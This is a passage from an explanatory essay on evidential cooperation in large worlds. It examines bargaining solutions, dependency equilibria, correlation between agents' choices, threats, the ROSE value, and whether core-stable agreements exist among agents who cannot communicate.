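Two changes to the model remove the delay. If only one player might be stubborn, the other gives in almost immediately. And if there are stubborn types with many different demands, delay disappears as stubbornness becomes rare, because modest demands have an advantage over greedy ones. Suppose one player demands 55% and the other 60%. The more modest player concedes at a faster rate, so holding out is stronger evidence that he is stubborn. To make up for this, the greedier player has to concede at the start with a probability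 of 40% if $z$ is 1%, and 78% if it is one in a million. Both players therefore moderate their demands, and equally patient players end up with nearly equal shares. If they differ in patience, they divide the pie as in Rubinstein's model with frequent offers.

In both settings, agents imitate a rare type because they would do worse if they revealed themselves. If the players in the prisoner's dilemma were sure of each other's types, they would defect throughout, so imitating a cooperator creates gains that both share. Bargainers who were sure of each other's types would agree at once, so doubt can't increase the total, and imitating a stubborn type wastes part of it. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma can also act like cooperators indefinitely, while bargainers who each demand 60% of the pie can't both get it.

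### Starting small

A long experiment may be too risky for Alice if she thinks most partners will betray her. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson (2002) studied partners who can choose how much is at stake. In the best equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time. Good and bad types separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

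For example, suppose 10% of potential partners are good. When the stakes are $x$, a good partner gains $x$ from mutual cooperation. A bad partner gains nothing from it, but gains $x$ by betraying someone who cooperates. The victim loses $x$, mutual betrayal gives both nothing, and any betrayal ends the relationship. The discount factor is 0.85, so a gain of 1 in every later round is worth 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.67 now.

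If the stakes are 1 from the start, a good partner expects to lose 0.8 in the first round and gain 0.1 × 5.67 ≈ 0.57 afterwards, and so does better to stay out. Lowering the first-round stakes to 0.1 cuts the expected loss to 0.08, which makes the relationship worth starting.

This works only if bad partners betray in the first round. One who does so expects to gain 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. One who waits for the higher stakes expects to gain 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, but will probably be betrayed first by another bad partner, at an expected loss of 0.09, so bad partners do better by betraying at once. If the first stakes were only 0.01, they would wait, and cooperation in the first round would not be evidence that a partner is good. The first stakes therefore have to be small enough for good partners to accept the risk, but large enough that bad partners won't pretend to be good.

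### Acting once and never observing the result

Agents in ECL can't do any of this. A civilisation can't prove that it has little to spare by refusing an offer and waiting, because nobody sees the refusal. It can't use tit for tat, which requires knowing the other's last move. It could spread its help over a million years, starting with a small amount, but it would never find out whether anyone had responded. However long it acts, a reputation is no more use to it than to a player in the last round of a repeated game.

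An isolated agent is also protected from stubborn partners, since nobody can win concessions from it by waiting. But if it starts out believing that 1% of distant agents are cooperators, nothing those agents do can change that estimate, so it needs a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on how they respond.

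## Why would an agent keep its side with cooperators it cannot contact?

In Nash's model, the agents choose an outcome and then carry it out. People who sign a contract can usually count on each other to keep it because a court would enforce it or because breaking it would ruin their reputation. Civilisations that can never interact have neither safeguard. Each must decide alone whether to devote any resources to the others' aims, and its decision can't cause the others to do anything.

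Under standard game theory, none of the agents would help the others. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type does the best it can given its beliefs and treats the others' actions as independent of its own. When utilities are additively separable, an agent that reasons this way can improve only the part of its utility that comes from its own action. Treutlein proves that in every Bayesian Nash equilibrium of his model, each type therefore takes the action that best serves its own aims in its own universe. This holds however many potential partners there are and however much they could all gain.

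Game theorists also study correlated equilibria, in which actions can depend on a shared signal. At a traffic light, for example, one driver stops while the other goes, and neither wants to disobey. Each driver, in deciding whether to obey, assumes that the other will obey regardless. If the signal were for Alice and Bob to keep their deal, Alice would likewise assume that Bob will keep it whatever she does, and she could raise her utility from 11.31 to 13.15 by breaking it. Each agent does better by serving itself whatever the others do, so no signal can give any of them a reason to help.

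### Treating a choice as evidence

An agent that reasons evidentially treats its own choice as evidence about what the others will do. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives the example of two players who can each pay 1 dollar to give the other 3. If they are exact copies, they either both pay and gain 2 dollars each, or both refuse and gain nothing. Now suppose they are only similar, and each believes that if it pays, the other is 50 percentage points more likely to pay than if it refuses. A player who pays then expects 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars more than one who refuses.

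This difference of 50 percentage points is the strength of the link between the two choices. Paying is worthwhile here if the link is stronger than one third. A high probability that the other player will pay is not enough, because if that probability is 90% whatever the first player does, the first player simply loses a dollar by paying.

In the earlier deal between Alice and Bob, Alice gives up 1.85 units of utility and receives 3.15 if Bob does his part, so she needs a link of at least 0.59. Bob gives up 1.24 and receives 1.92, so he needs a link of at least 0.65.

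The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised the dependency equilibrium for agents who reason this way, and Treutlein extended it to agents of unknown type. The extended version starts from a joint belief $s$, which gives a probability to every combination of actions for every combination of types. Let $EU_i(s; a, t)$ be the utility that agent $i$ of type $t$ expects under $s$, given that it takes action $a$. The belief is a dependency equilibrium if, for each agent and type, every action with positive probability has the highest expected utility.

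This definition needs one refinement, because conditional probabilities are undefined for an action that has probability zero. Treutlein, like Spohn, therefore requires a sequence of beliefs $s_1, s_2, \dots$ that approaches $s$ and gives every action some positive probability. For each action $a$ that has positive probability under $s$, and every alternative $a'$, we need

$$\lim_{r\to\infty} EU_i(s_r; a, t) \;\geq\; \lim_{r\to\infty} EU_i(s_r; a', t).$$

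For Alice and Bob, with only two actions each, these beliefs could be as follows.

| | Bob keeps to the deal | Bob serves himself |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps to the deal | $1 - 1/r$ | 0 |
| Alice serves herself | 0 | $1/r$ |

Given that Alice keeps to the deal, Bob certainly does too, and she gets 11.31. Given that she serves herself, Bob does the same, and she gets 10. The same comparison favours the deal for Bob. As $r$ grows, the belief approaches certainty that both keep to the deal, so both keeping to it is a dependency equilibrium.

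Treutlein proves a general result, which Spohn had proved for two players. Take any plan that assigns an action to each type. If it gives every type at least as much as some Bayesian Nash equilibrium does, it is a dependency equilibrium. The proof builds the beliefs in three steps:

1. Give the plan a probability close to 1.
2. Give a probability of about $1/r$ to everyone following the Bayesian Nash equilibrium instead.
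3. Some actions belong to neither, such as Alice spending 5 units on Bob. Give these a total probability of about $1/r^2$, and suppose that when one agent takes such an action, the others follow the Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

An agent that departs from the plan must then conclude, in the limit, that the others are following the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It can therefore get at most its equilibrium payoff, which is no more than the plan gives it, so the plan is its best choice. Nash's solution gives everyone at least as much as the disagreement point, so it is a dependency equilibrium whenever the disagreement point is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

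Conversely, Treutlein proves that if the agents' choices are independent under every belief in the sequence, a dependency equilibrium is always a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. So cooperation depends entirely on links between the agents' choices, and the proof of the original theorem assumes the strongest kind of link. That theorem shows that Alice can consistently believe Bob will serve himself if she serves herself, but it gives her no reason to believe it.

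Alice may also doubt that evidential decision theory is correct. Treutlein mentions a possible wager for this case. If the theory is right, her choice is evidence about a vast number of agents, so far more is at stake than if it is wrong. Even a small credence in the theory might therefore be enough to act on. This argument will not persuade people who distrust small probabilities of huge payoffs.

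### Finding the same compromise

Many outcomes meet the theorem's condition. For Alice and Bob, they include every compromise that gives her at least 10 and him at least 3.16, however wasteful. Serving oneself is also a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein's more general version of the theorem lets the others respond to a departure with any fixed behaviour, even one that is not an equilibrium. If agents can harm each other, a plan may qualify even if it is worse for all of them than serving themselves, because each may believe that departing from it is correlated with hostility from everyone else.

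Agents who cannot talk need some other way to settle on one outcome. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out. If two strangers must separately propose a division of 100 coins and get nothing unless their proposals match, both will probably propose an even split. Treutlein suggests that Nash's solution might stand out in the same way. It is simple to state, it follows from plausible axioms, and several models of haggling lead to it.

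One of the axioms, which Terje Lensberg proposed in 1988, suits large groups. It says that if some agents accept what the solution gives them and the others renegotiate over what remains, the others will reach the same division again. Only Nash's solution satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance.

Treutlein also gives an example against the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Three agents must divide a surplus of one unit between two goals. Two agents share one goal, and the third has the other. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each goal half a unit, although one has twice as many supporters. If $x$ goes to the shared goal, the Nash solution maximizes $x \cdot x \cdot (1-x)$, which gives that goal two thirds of a unit.

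As further evidence, Treutlein reports that literature searches on haggling models find more than ten times as many papers for Nash's solution as for its rival, though he grants that this may be because Nash was famous and came first. Aliens would not share that history, so the formula's simplicity is much better evidence than its popularity. He also says that moving from "we would find these axioms" to "they would find them too" is a judgement of psychological plausibility that no equilibrium analysis supports.

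Even agents who all choose Nash's solution may not know which actions to take to reach it. Suppose each of two agents can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, including pairs that harm one of them, and both get 0 without a deal. Nash's solution is (1, 1). They can reach it if each produces (0.5, 0.5), or if one produces (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2). But if one produces (2, −1) and the other (0.5, 0.5), the total is (2.5, −0.5), and the second agent is worse off than without a deal.

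Treutlein shows that with additively separable utilities, such mix-ups can shift utility from one agent to another but never waste it, because any combination of actions that could each be part of the solution is still Pareto optimal. If the boundary of the feasible set has no flat stretches, each agent has only one suitable contribution, so the mix-ups cannot happen.

### The same weights for everyone

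A common outcome also requires common weights. As we saw with Alice and Bob, agents who value each other's utilities at different rates miss gains from trade. To see how much they lose, suppose two agents can each produce any pair of utilities in the quarter-circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \leq 1$. This is the case if each agent divides one unit of resources between two aims, and the utility from each aim is the square root of the resources it receives.

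If the first agent weights the two utilities 1:1 and the second weights them 2:1, the first produces (0.71, 0.71) and the second produces (0.89, 0.45). Their total is (1.60, 1.15), about 1.3% short of the frontier.

In general, the total is $\cos(\theta/2)$ times the frontier value, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two agents' weight vectors.

| First agent's weights | Second agent's weights | Total utilities | Distance short of the frontier |
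|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1:1 | 1.41, 1.41 | 0 |
| 1:1 | 2:1 | 1.60, 1.15 | 1.3% |
| 2:1 | 1:2 | 1.34, 1.34 | 5.1% |
| 1:1 | 1:10 | 0.81, 1.70 | 5.8% |
| 1:0 | 0:1 | 1, 1 | 29% |

The last row is the outcome without a compromise. Small mismatches still capture most of the gains from compromise, but a larger one can leave an agent worse off than with no compromise at all. In the fourth row, the first agent is impartial and the second favours itself ten to one. The first agent gets 0.81, less than the 1 it would get if both served themselves. This happens whenever the second agent weights its own utility more than about 3.3 times as heavily as the first agent's. So agents with slightly different ideas of a fair compromise can safely cooperate, but an impartial agent takes a serious risk if it misjudges how impartial the others are.

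Oesterheld proposed to find the common weights by normalising everyone's utility functions and adding them up. Harsanyi's theorem supports using a sum. If a compromise utility function never ranks an option below one that is no better for anyone, it must be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions, with no negative weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. One way to set them is to normalise by variance, which has some support from voting theory. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed in 2020 that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, this gives all voters an equal chance of changing which option wins.

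Treutlein's counterexample, in which one agent ends at −1 and the other at 3, shows why equal influence is not enough. The first agent can give the second 3 units by giving up 1. The second agent's only alternative to serving itself lowers the first agent's utility by 3 and its own by 1, so it has nothing to trade. The two utility functions have equal variances, so normalising them changes nothing, and the rule requires the first agent to make a gift.

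An agent might accept this if it reasoned as though it could have been either of them. Treutlein replies that even such an agent has prior beliefs about its position, and will refuse if those beliefs lead it to expect a loss. He leaves open when normalisation would benefit everyone. In a large population, an agent that loses to one type could gain more from others, so the counterexample does not show that variance weights usually fail.

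Weights derived from Nash's solution avoid the difficulty because they come from an outcome that already benefits everyone. Each agent's weight is one divided by its gain at that outcome. Alice gains 1.31 and Bob 0.68, so his utility counts 1.92 times as much as hers, which is the rate they used earlier.

### When the agents face different choices

A player facing a copy of itself knows what it would mean for the copy to do the same, but if a civilisation could build hospitals for strangers, it is not obvious what the matching action would be for aliens who want mathematical theorems. Finnveden suggests that the match is in how the agents decide. Each agent looks for a joint policy that divides the gains fairly and that every agent would expect to benefit from, then carries out its own part. Agents who decide this way are making much the same choice, even if the policy assigns them very different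 actions.

For example, suppose the first player can pay 1 dollar to give the second player 5 dollars, while the second can transfer any amount to the first. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the second player transfers 2.33 dollars, the first expects to gain 0.5 × 2.33 − 1 ≈ 0.17 dollars and the second expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 2.33 ≈ 0.17 dollars. Finnveden thinks equal gains would be the most natural choice here.

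To find out when any such deal exists, let $l_A$ be what Alice loses by doing her part and $g_A$ what she gains if Bob does his, with $l_B$ and $g_B$ defined in the same way for Bob. Let $c_{AB}$ be the link that Alice sees between her choice and Bob's, and $c_{BA}$ the link that Bob sees. If Bob can scale his contribution by any factor $k$, both benefit when

$$c_{AB}\,k\,g_A > l_A \quad\text{and}\quad c_{BA}\,g_B > k\,l_B.$$

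Multiplying the two conditions removes $k$. Some suitable $k$ exists exactly when

$$c_{AB}\,c_{BA}\cdot\frac{g_A\,g_B}{l_A\,l_B} > 1.$$

In the example with dollars, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25.

Finnveden applies this to "clippers", who want paperclips, and "staplers", who want staples. A clipper can make six staples with the resources it needs for one paperclip, while a stapler needs the same resources for either item. Each agent sees a link of 0.1 with agents of the other kind. For a single clipper and a single stapler, the left side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, so no deal is possible.

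With huge numbers of both, as we saw earlier, an agent loses mainly because others of its own kind compromise too. Their choices are also only partly linked to its own. Let $c_{AA}$ and $c_{BB}$ be the links within each group. The condition becomes

$$\frac{c_{AB}\,c_{BA}}{c_{AA}\,c_{BB}}\cdot\frac{g_A\,g_B}{l_A\,l_B} > 1.$$

If the links within each group are 0.2, the left side is ¼ × 6 = 1.5, and trade is possible. When the groups are the same size, both groups benefit if each stapler makes between two and three paperclips for every paperclip a clipper gives up. The condition doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, because a smaller group can give more per member.

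Finnveden admits that the calculation assumes common knowledge of the links and the options. It also covers only two choices, following the procedure or ignoring the others. Agents might prefer other schemes, including ones that leave somebody out.

### Are the linked agents the ones who want something else?

DiGiovanni objects that an agent's choices are linked mostly to those of agents who share its values, and doubts that ECL can guide the decisions of humans and early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. If links within each group are ten times as strong as links between groups, the first fraction in the condition for large worlds is 1/100. The two groups can then trade only if the product of their advantages in helping each other exceeds 100, for example if each can produce eleven units for the other by giving up one of its own. Diminishing returns provide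 some opportunities like this, because the first bit of help takes little from the helper, but these opportunities run out quickly.

*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Buhler, 2023) explains why agents whose choices are linked might share values. Buhler argues that for two agents' choices to be linked, both must accept a suitable decision theory, process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Human reasoning is so sensitive to mood and circumstance that the same person may reach unrelated conclusions from the same argument on two different days. Two agents who meet all these conditions probably have similar origins, just as two animals that look and behave alike usually share an ancestor, and are therefore likely to have similar values. Any linked agents with different values would be so unusual that nobody could predict what they want. Buhler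 accepts ECL in theory but concludes that people should act as they would have done without it.

This argument treats a link as either present or absent, which Buhler acknowledges is a simplification. If links vary in strength, their fragility matters less than it seems. If a change of mood can break the link between a person and their near-copy, links with agents who share their values are weak too, and trade depends only on how strong those links are relative to links with agents who have different values. Buhler therefore also needs the claim that differences in values weaken links much more than differences in mood or upbringing do. The comparison with animals gives this claim some support but doesn't establish the size of the effect.

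Oesterheld is more optimistic, because agents can follow evidential decision theory whatever their values. He also argues that weak links are enough in a large universe. Suppose 99.99% of agents have no link to us, but a billion others are each 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. Our cooperation is then evidence of ten million more cooperators. But this does not answer DiGiovanni's objection, because a larger population also multiplies the losses from agents who share our values.

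Oesterheld also argues that the agents one helps need not be those who help in return. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A, and each gives up 1 unit to provide 3. No two of them can trade with each other. Yet if A's helping B makes it 50 percentage points more likely that C helps A, A expects to gain 0.5 units by helping. A benefits because its choice is linked to C's, although C gets nothing from A. An agent may therefore help others who have nothing to offer it, or whose choices have no link to its own.

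This considerably widens the range of possible trades, but it only partly answers the objection. At least one agent with different values must still be linked to A, or nobody would be more likely to help A. A longer chain of helpers would not remove this requirement if A were linked only to agents who share its values.

Oesterheld also considers whether some links might be negative, so that one agent's cooperation makes others less likely to cooperate. He finds this implausible, since learning that one agent cooperates would normally make us expect more cooperation from the rest. Negative links are also limited mathematically. If each of $n$ agents either cooperates or doesn't, the average covariance between two agents' choices can't be below $-1/(4(n-1))$, because the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative. The average covariance can be as high as 1/4, so in a large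 population the average link can be much more strongly positive than negative.

However, the limit applies only to the average. Suppose two equally large groups have different values, everyone within a group makes the same choice, and the two groups always make opposite choices. The average covariance is then exactly at the limit, which is almost zero in a large population. But an agent that cooperated would expect everyone who shares its values to cooperate and everyone in the other group to refuse. The mathematics does not rule this out, so the reply depends on this case being implausible.

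### Links that nobody can check

An agent that can observe others can test its predictions about what they will do, but not its beliefs about what they would have done if it had chosen differently. Suppose Alice decides against a commitment because she expects Bob to respond badly, when he would in fact have cooperated. Neither finds out, so neither has a reason to revise the methods that led them to miss the deal. Two agents who have both predicted very well could therefore keep disagreeing about how strongly their choices are linked. Some writers conclude that these links are partly subjective, and that better reasoning would not necessarily bring different agents' estimates together. In ECL, agents don't even learn how the others responded to the choice they did make.

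Such disagreement can prevent a trade. If the clippers still see a link of 0.1 with the staplers, but the staplers see a link of only 0.02 with the clippers, the left side of Finnveden's condition falls from 1.5 to 0.3. The definition of a dependency equilibrium excludes such cases because it assumes that all agents share the same joint belief. Treutlein considers this assumption too restrictive unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation aligns the agents' beliefs.

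Treutlein sees a related difficulty in how agents form these beliefs. To estimate what a similar agent will do, Alice has to consider how it estimates what she will do, and her answer may depend on what she has already committed to. She can't work out the links before choosing, because working them out involves making part of the choice. Treutlein thinks people still need some beliefs about other agents, and that imagining how a negotiation would go can help improve those beliefs.

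Agents can disagree widely about how much their choices reveal about others and still trade, as long as they roughly agree on how much weaker the links between groups are than the links within them. This is because, as Finnveden points out, the condition for trade depends only on the relative strength of the links. If the clippers think all their links are half as strong as before, $c_{AB}$ and $c_{AA}$ both halve and the result is unchanged. DiGiovanni and Buhler dispute how much weaker the links between groups are, and no observation could settle the question.

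## Will the cooperators hold together in one agreement?

In a bargaining problem, one refusal prevents any deal, but real negotiators can often go ahead without the party that refuses. If three countries are discussing a trade deal and one asks for too much, the other two can sign their own. Agents in ECL could do something similar without any contact by choosing whose values to include in their compromise.

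An outcome is stable if no group of agents can break away and make all its members better off. The set of stable outcomes, called the core, can be empty. Suppose three people decide by majority vote how to divide a dollar. In any division, some pair gets less than the whole dollar between them, and that pair can vote to split the whole dollar so that both get more.

Treutlein thinks a compromise in ECL should be stable, because agents who could do better in a smaller group would probably choose that group. The Nash bargaining solution is not always stable in this sense.

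### An agent with little to offer

In Treutlein's first example, three agents each choose an action, or divide their effort between several. The table shows what each action adds to the utilities of agents 1, 2 and 3.

| | Serve itself | Help agents 1 and 2 | Help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Agent 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Agent 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | – |

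If all three agents serve themselves, each gets 3. From that starting point, Nash's solution has agents 1 and 2 spend two thirds of their effort helping everyone and one third helping only each other, while agent 3 still serves itself. The utilities are then (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). Agent 3 gains the most and contributes nothing, because Nash's formula treats its consent as necessary. But agents 1 and 2 can get 5 each by helping only each other, whatever agent 3 does. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the same problem, with utilities of about (4.41, 4.41, 5.35).

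The outcome (5, 5, 3) is stable, and agent 3 gets exactly 3 in every stable outcome. Whenever agents 1 and 2 switch effort from each other to everyone, they each lose 0.5 and agent 3 gains 2. Agent 3 could make up their loss only by giving up 3, which is more than it gained. So agent 3 gains nothing from the agreement in any stable outcome.

### A compromise that hurts an outsider

In the second example, agents 1 and 2 each have their own goal as well as a shared one. Agent 3 benefits when they pursue their separate goals.

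| | Pursue its own goal | Pursue the shared goal | Help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Agent 2 | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Agent 3 | 0, 0, 5 | – | – |

If each agent pursues its own goal, they get (5, 5, 15). All three would do better under Nash's solution, (6, 6, 17), in which agents 1 and 2 help everyone. But agents 1 and 2 can get 8 each from their shared goal, which leaves agent 3 with 5.

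No stable agreement gives every agent at least what it had at the start. Agent 3 starts with 15, but it gets at most 10 in any outcome that agents 1 and 2 can't both improve on by cooperating without agent 3. It starts with 15 because the other two aren't cooperating, and it can't prevent them from doing so.

### Why some outcome is always stable

Whether a stable outcome exists depends on what a group expects outsiders to do when it breaks away. If it expects them to go back to pursuing their own interests, the core can be empty, as the second example shows. Treutlein instead assumes that outsiders may form groups and make efficient compromises, and that the breakaway group prepares for whichever of these responses would be worst for it. He proves that under this assumption the core is never empty if utilities are additively separable and everyone has complete information.

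The proof uses a 1967 theorem by Herbert Scarf. We can see the main idea with three agents. Suppose that each of the three possible pairs could promise its members certain utilities, and that both of an agent's pairs promise it the same utility. Then all three agents together can deliver these utilities if each spends half its effort on what it would do in one pair and half on what it would do in the other.

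Agent 1 then gets half of what its partner in each pair would do for it, and half of what it would do for itself in each pair. It also gets something from the effort that agents 2 and 3 spend on their own pair. That is at least as much as agent 1 was counting on from outsiders, because it had prepared for the worst compromise they might make. So the whole group can match anything that the three pairs could all promise. Scarf showed that if this holds for every such combination of groups, some outcome is stable.

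The argument fails if agents expect outsiders to serve themselves. In the second example, agent 3 would then expect to get 5 from each of the others, but they give it nothing while they work on their shared goal.

The theorem guarantees a stable outcome but does not specify which one, and the outcome may not appeal to everyone. In the second example, (8, 8, 5) is stable.

### What counts as having no agreement?

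So far, the disagreement point has been what agents get by serving themselves. The second example is a strong argument against this choice, because there the disagreement point guarantees agent 3 a payoff that no stable agreement can provide.

Treutlein suggests an alternative disagreement point, where each agent's utility is the most it can get when the others make whichever efficient compromises are worst for it. Some stable outcome always gives everyone at least this much. Treutlein presents this as a way to reach a stable bargaining solution, but Nash's solution can still be unstable when calculated from this point.

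| Example | Disagreement point | Nash's solution | What agents 1 and 2 can get by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, self-interested default | 3, 3, 3 | 4.33, 4.33, 5.67 | 5 each |
| First, Treutlein's alternative | 3, 3, 3 | 4.33, 4.33, 5.67 | 5 each |
| Second, self-interested default | 5, 5, 15 | 6, 6, 17 | 8 each |
| Second, Treutlein's alternative | 5, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 11 | 8 each |

Using a stable outcome as the disagreement point would solve this only by assuming the answer. No outcome is better for everyone than a stable one, so there would be no gains left for Nash's formula to divide.

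Nash proposed another disagreement point in 1953. Each agent first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the agents then apply Nash's solution with these threats as the disagreement point. Treutlein gives an example with two agents. The first agent's payoff comes first.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent serves itself | Second agent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
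| First agent serves itself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without the last column this is a prisoner's dilemma. If both serve themselves they get (3, 3), and Nash's solution from that point is (4, 4). But an attack costs the second agent only 1 and costs the first 6. The second agent therefore threatens to attack, and the disagreement point becomes (−3, 2). Nash's solution is now (2.5, 4.75), so the first agent does worse than if neither had cooperated at all. (The paper gives the result as (5.5, 2.75), which measures both payoffs from the threat point.)

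Treutlein proves that this outcome is still a dependency equilibrium, but he doubts that threats matter much in ECL. Agents can't announce threats, carrying one out would hurt the agent that made it, and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. He doesn't rule threats out, though, because agents in ECL don't actually bargain either, and bargaining theory may still apply to them.

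### The ROSE value

Treutlein points to work on threat-resistant bargaining as a possible solution. The best-known proposal in that work is the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), which a writer using the name Diffractor introduced in 2022. It is meant to stop agents from profiting by finding better ways to hurt each other.

For example, suppose Bob owns a factory upstream of Alice's farm, and they can pay each other. If he runs it as he likes, he gets 4 and she gets 0. If he runs it cleanly, he gets 2 and she gets 6. He can also dump waste in the river, which gives him 3 and her −10. Running it cleanly gives the largest total, 8, and they have to agree on how much Alice will pay him to do that.

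Under Nash's threat approach, Bob threatens to dump, because that puts him furthest ahead of Alice. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes a version for many agents, in which two opposing sides each try to maximise their lead over the other. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob just enough to make running the factory cleanly as good for him as his favourite action. The table shows what each ends up with after payment.

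| If Bob dumps waste | Self-interested default | Nash's threats | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob gets 3, Alice −10 | Alice 2, Bob 6 | Alice −2.5, Bob 10.5 | Alice 4, Bob 4 |
| Bob gets 3, Alice −20 | Alice 2, Bob 6 | Alice −7.5, Bob 15.5 | Alice 4, Bob 4 |
| Bob gets 4.01, Alice −10 | Alice −3.0, Bob 11.0 | Alice −3.0, Bob 11.0 | Alice 3.99, Bob 4.01 |

With Nash's threats, Bob earns more if his waste is more poisonous. The self-interested default avoids this as long as Bob prefers running the factory as he likes to dumping. If dumping becomes very slightly better for him, it becomes his default and Alice's payoff falls by 5, while the ROSE value changes by only 0.01.

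Bob might object that he gets none of the gain from running the factory cleanly. This happens because only he can act, while Alice can only pay. When both can act, the ROSE value averages over who moves first, and each can claim some of the gain when moving first.

Under the ROSE value, an agent can still profit from some threats, namely actions that would hurt the other agent only if it responded in a way the threatener disliked. The threatener's profit depends on what it can get the other agent to do, not on how much damage it can cause. Without money, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE outcomes, and Diffractor had not proved that every game has one. The ROSE value guarantees each agent what it could secure alone, but this doesn't stop a group from breaking away.

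### Offers that reveal who accepts them

So far, we have assumed that a group that breaks away knows exactly who its members are. If it doesn't, an offer to break away can be good or bad depending on who accepts it.

Suppose Alice and Bob belong to a larger agreement. Bob is rich or poor with equal probability, and only he knows which. Alice considers three offers that would take the two of them out of the agreement. If Bob refuses, the agreement stays in force.

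| | Alice, if Bob is rich | Alice, if Bob is poor | Rich Bob | Poor Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present agreement | 5 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Even offer | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Steep offer | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Generous offer | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The even offer would give Alice 5.5 on average if both kinds of Bob accepted it, but only a poor Bob does, so she gets 4. The steep offer would give her 4.5 on average if both accepted, but only a rich Bob does, so she gets 6. Both kinds accept the generous offer, so she gets 4.5 on average. Alice should therefore make only the steep offer.

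Economists have defined the core in several ways that treat such offers differently. Forges and Serrano (2011), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, trace the first two definitions to a 1978 paper by Robert Wilson. In his coarse core, members of a group do not share information and can break away only if every member expects to gain in every case that their common knowledge leaves open. None of Alice's offers qualifies, because the even offer hurts a rich Bob, the steep offer hurts a poor Bob, and the generous offer hurts Alice.

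In Wilson's fine core, a group can pool its information and break away in just those cases where all its members gain. If Bob is rich, both the steep offer and the generous offer meet this condition. But this assumes that Alice can find out that he is rich, and she can't learn that from his accepting the generous offer, because a poor Bob would accept it too.

Later definitions require the information to come from the offer itself. Each type decides whether to accept, and each member judges the offer by what it would get from the types that accept. Only the steep offer meets this requirement. The definitions differ in the procedures a group may use. The simplest allows one offer to one group, while others use a mediator who takes confidential reports and privately invites randomly chosen groups to leave.

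More outcomes are stable when it is harder for agents to break away. Wilson proved that the coarse core is never empty in the exchange economies he studied, but the fine core can be empty. Rajiv Vohra showed in 1999 that even the coarse core can be empty if agents also need an incentive to report their types honestly. Roger Myerson found that a core with this incentive requirement is not empty in economies with money if payments have to balance only on average.

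Agents who choose their groups before they learn their types don't have to consider what an offer reveals, but their agreement must still give them reason to report their types honestly. Forges and colleagues show that if agents can pay each other money, the core at this stage is nearly always non-empty. They also give an example of a well-behaved economy without such payments in which the core is empty. *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in Exchange Economies* (2006) gives examples in which the core is empty even with money, and shows that it is non-empty if, for instance, each agent's value for the goods depends only on its own independent information.

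### When outsiders' actions matter

Most of this work is about trade in goods, where a group that leaves can ignore what outsiders do. In ECL, a group that leaves has to consider what outsiders will do, because they may keep helping its members or stop.

Myerson's (1984) general model of cooperation with incomplete information allows for outsiders' actions. Each group threatens to use a particular mechanism if the rest refuse to cooperate. The agents then divide the gains equitably in virtual utility. But Forges and Serrano consider the choice of threats well justified only when a group's payoffs do not depend on outsiders.

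Omer Biran and Françoise Forges model groups that form before their members learn their types. Each group then does the best it can given what the others do. The model requires money and independent private information. Biran and Forges showed that stable outcomes exist in standard auctions, where bidders may form rings.

The result closest to ECL is in Askoura (2019), *An interim core for normal form games and exchange economies*. In one version of the model, agents act while they still know only their own information. Askoura proves that a stable outcome exists if each agent's utility is concave in everyone's actions taken together, meaning roughly that returns never increase. Additively separable utilities satisfy this condition when agents can divide their effort or randomise.

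But this kind of stability is easy to achieve, because Askoura assumes that outsiders will do whatever is worst for a group that breaks away, and that a group can break away only on the basis of its members' common knowledge. In ECL an agent knows only its own type, so if every combination of types is possible, a plan to break away would have to benefit every type that any member might be. So even if two types would do better without a third, they could not object to an agreement on that ground.

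### Leaving out a type

Yet this is the objection that matters most in ECL. Although an agent can't exclude a particular civilisation, it can stop helping a set of values. So we can treat each type as a single agent and ask whether a group of types could do better on its own.

Treutlein states his theorem only for complete information, but the proof should also work for types, because a type's expected utility is a sum of separate contributions too. The types can have different priors, but they must all know which types exist and what each believes. Treutlein leaves open what happens if some value systems are not additively separable, and how agents would choose among stable outcomes.

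Doubt about who will cooperate is not enough to hold a large agreement together. In the example with the shared goal, suppose agent 1 thinks that agent 2 will make the same choice with probability $q$ and will otherwise pursue its own goal. Helping everyone gives agent 1 an expected $3 + 3q$, the shared goal gives $4 + 4q$, and agent 1's own goal gives 5. The shared goal is better than helping everyone for any $q$. It is also better than agent 1's own goal when $q$ is above 1/4, whereas helping everyone is better than that goal only when $q$ is above 2/3.

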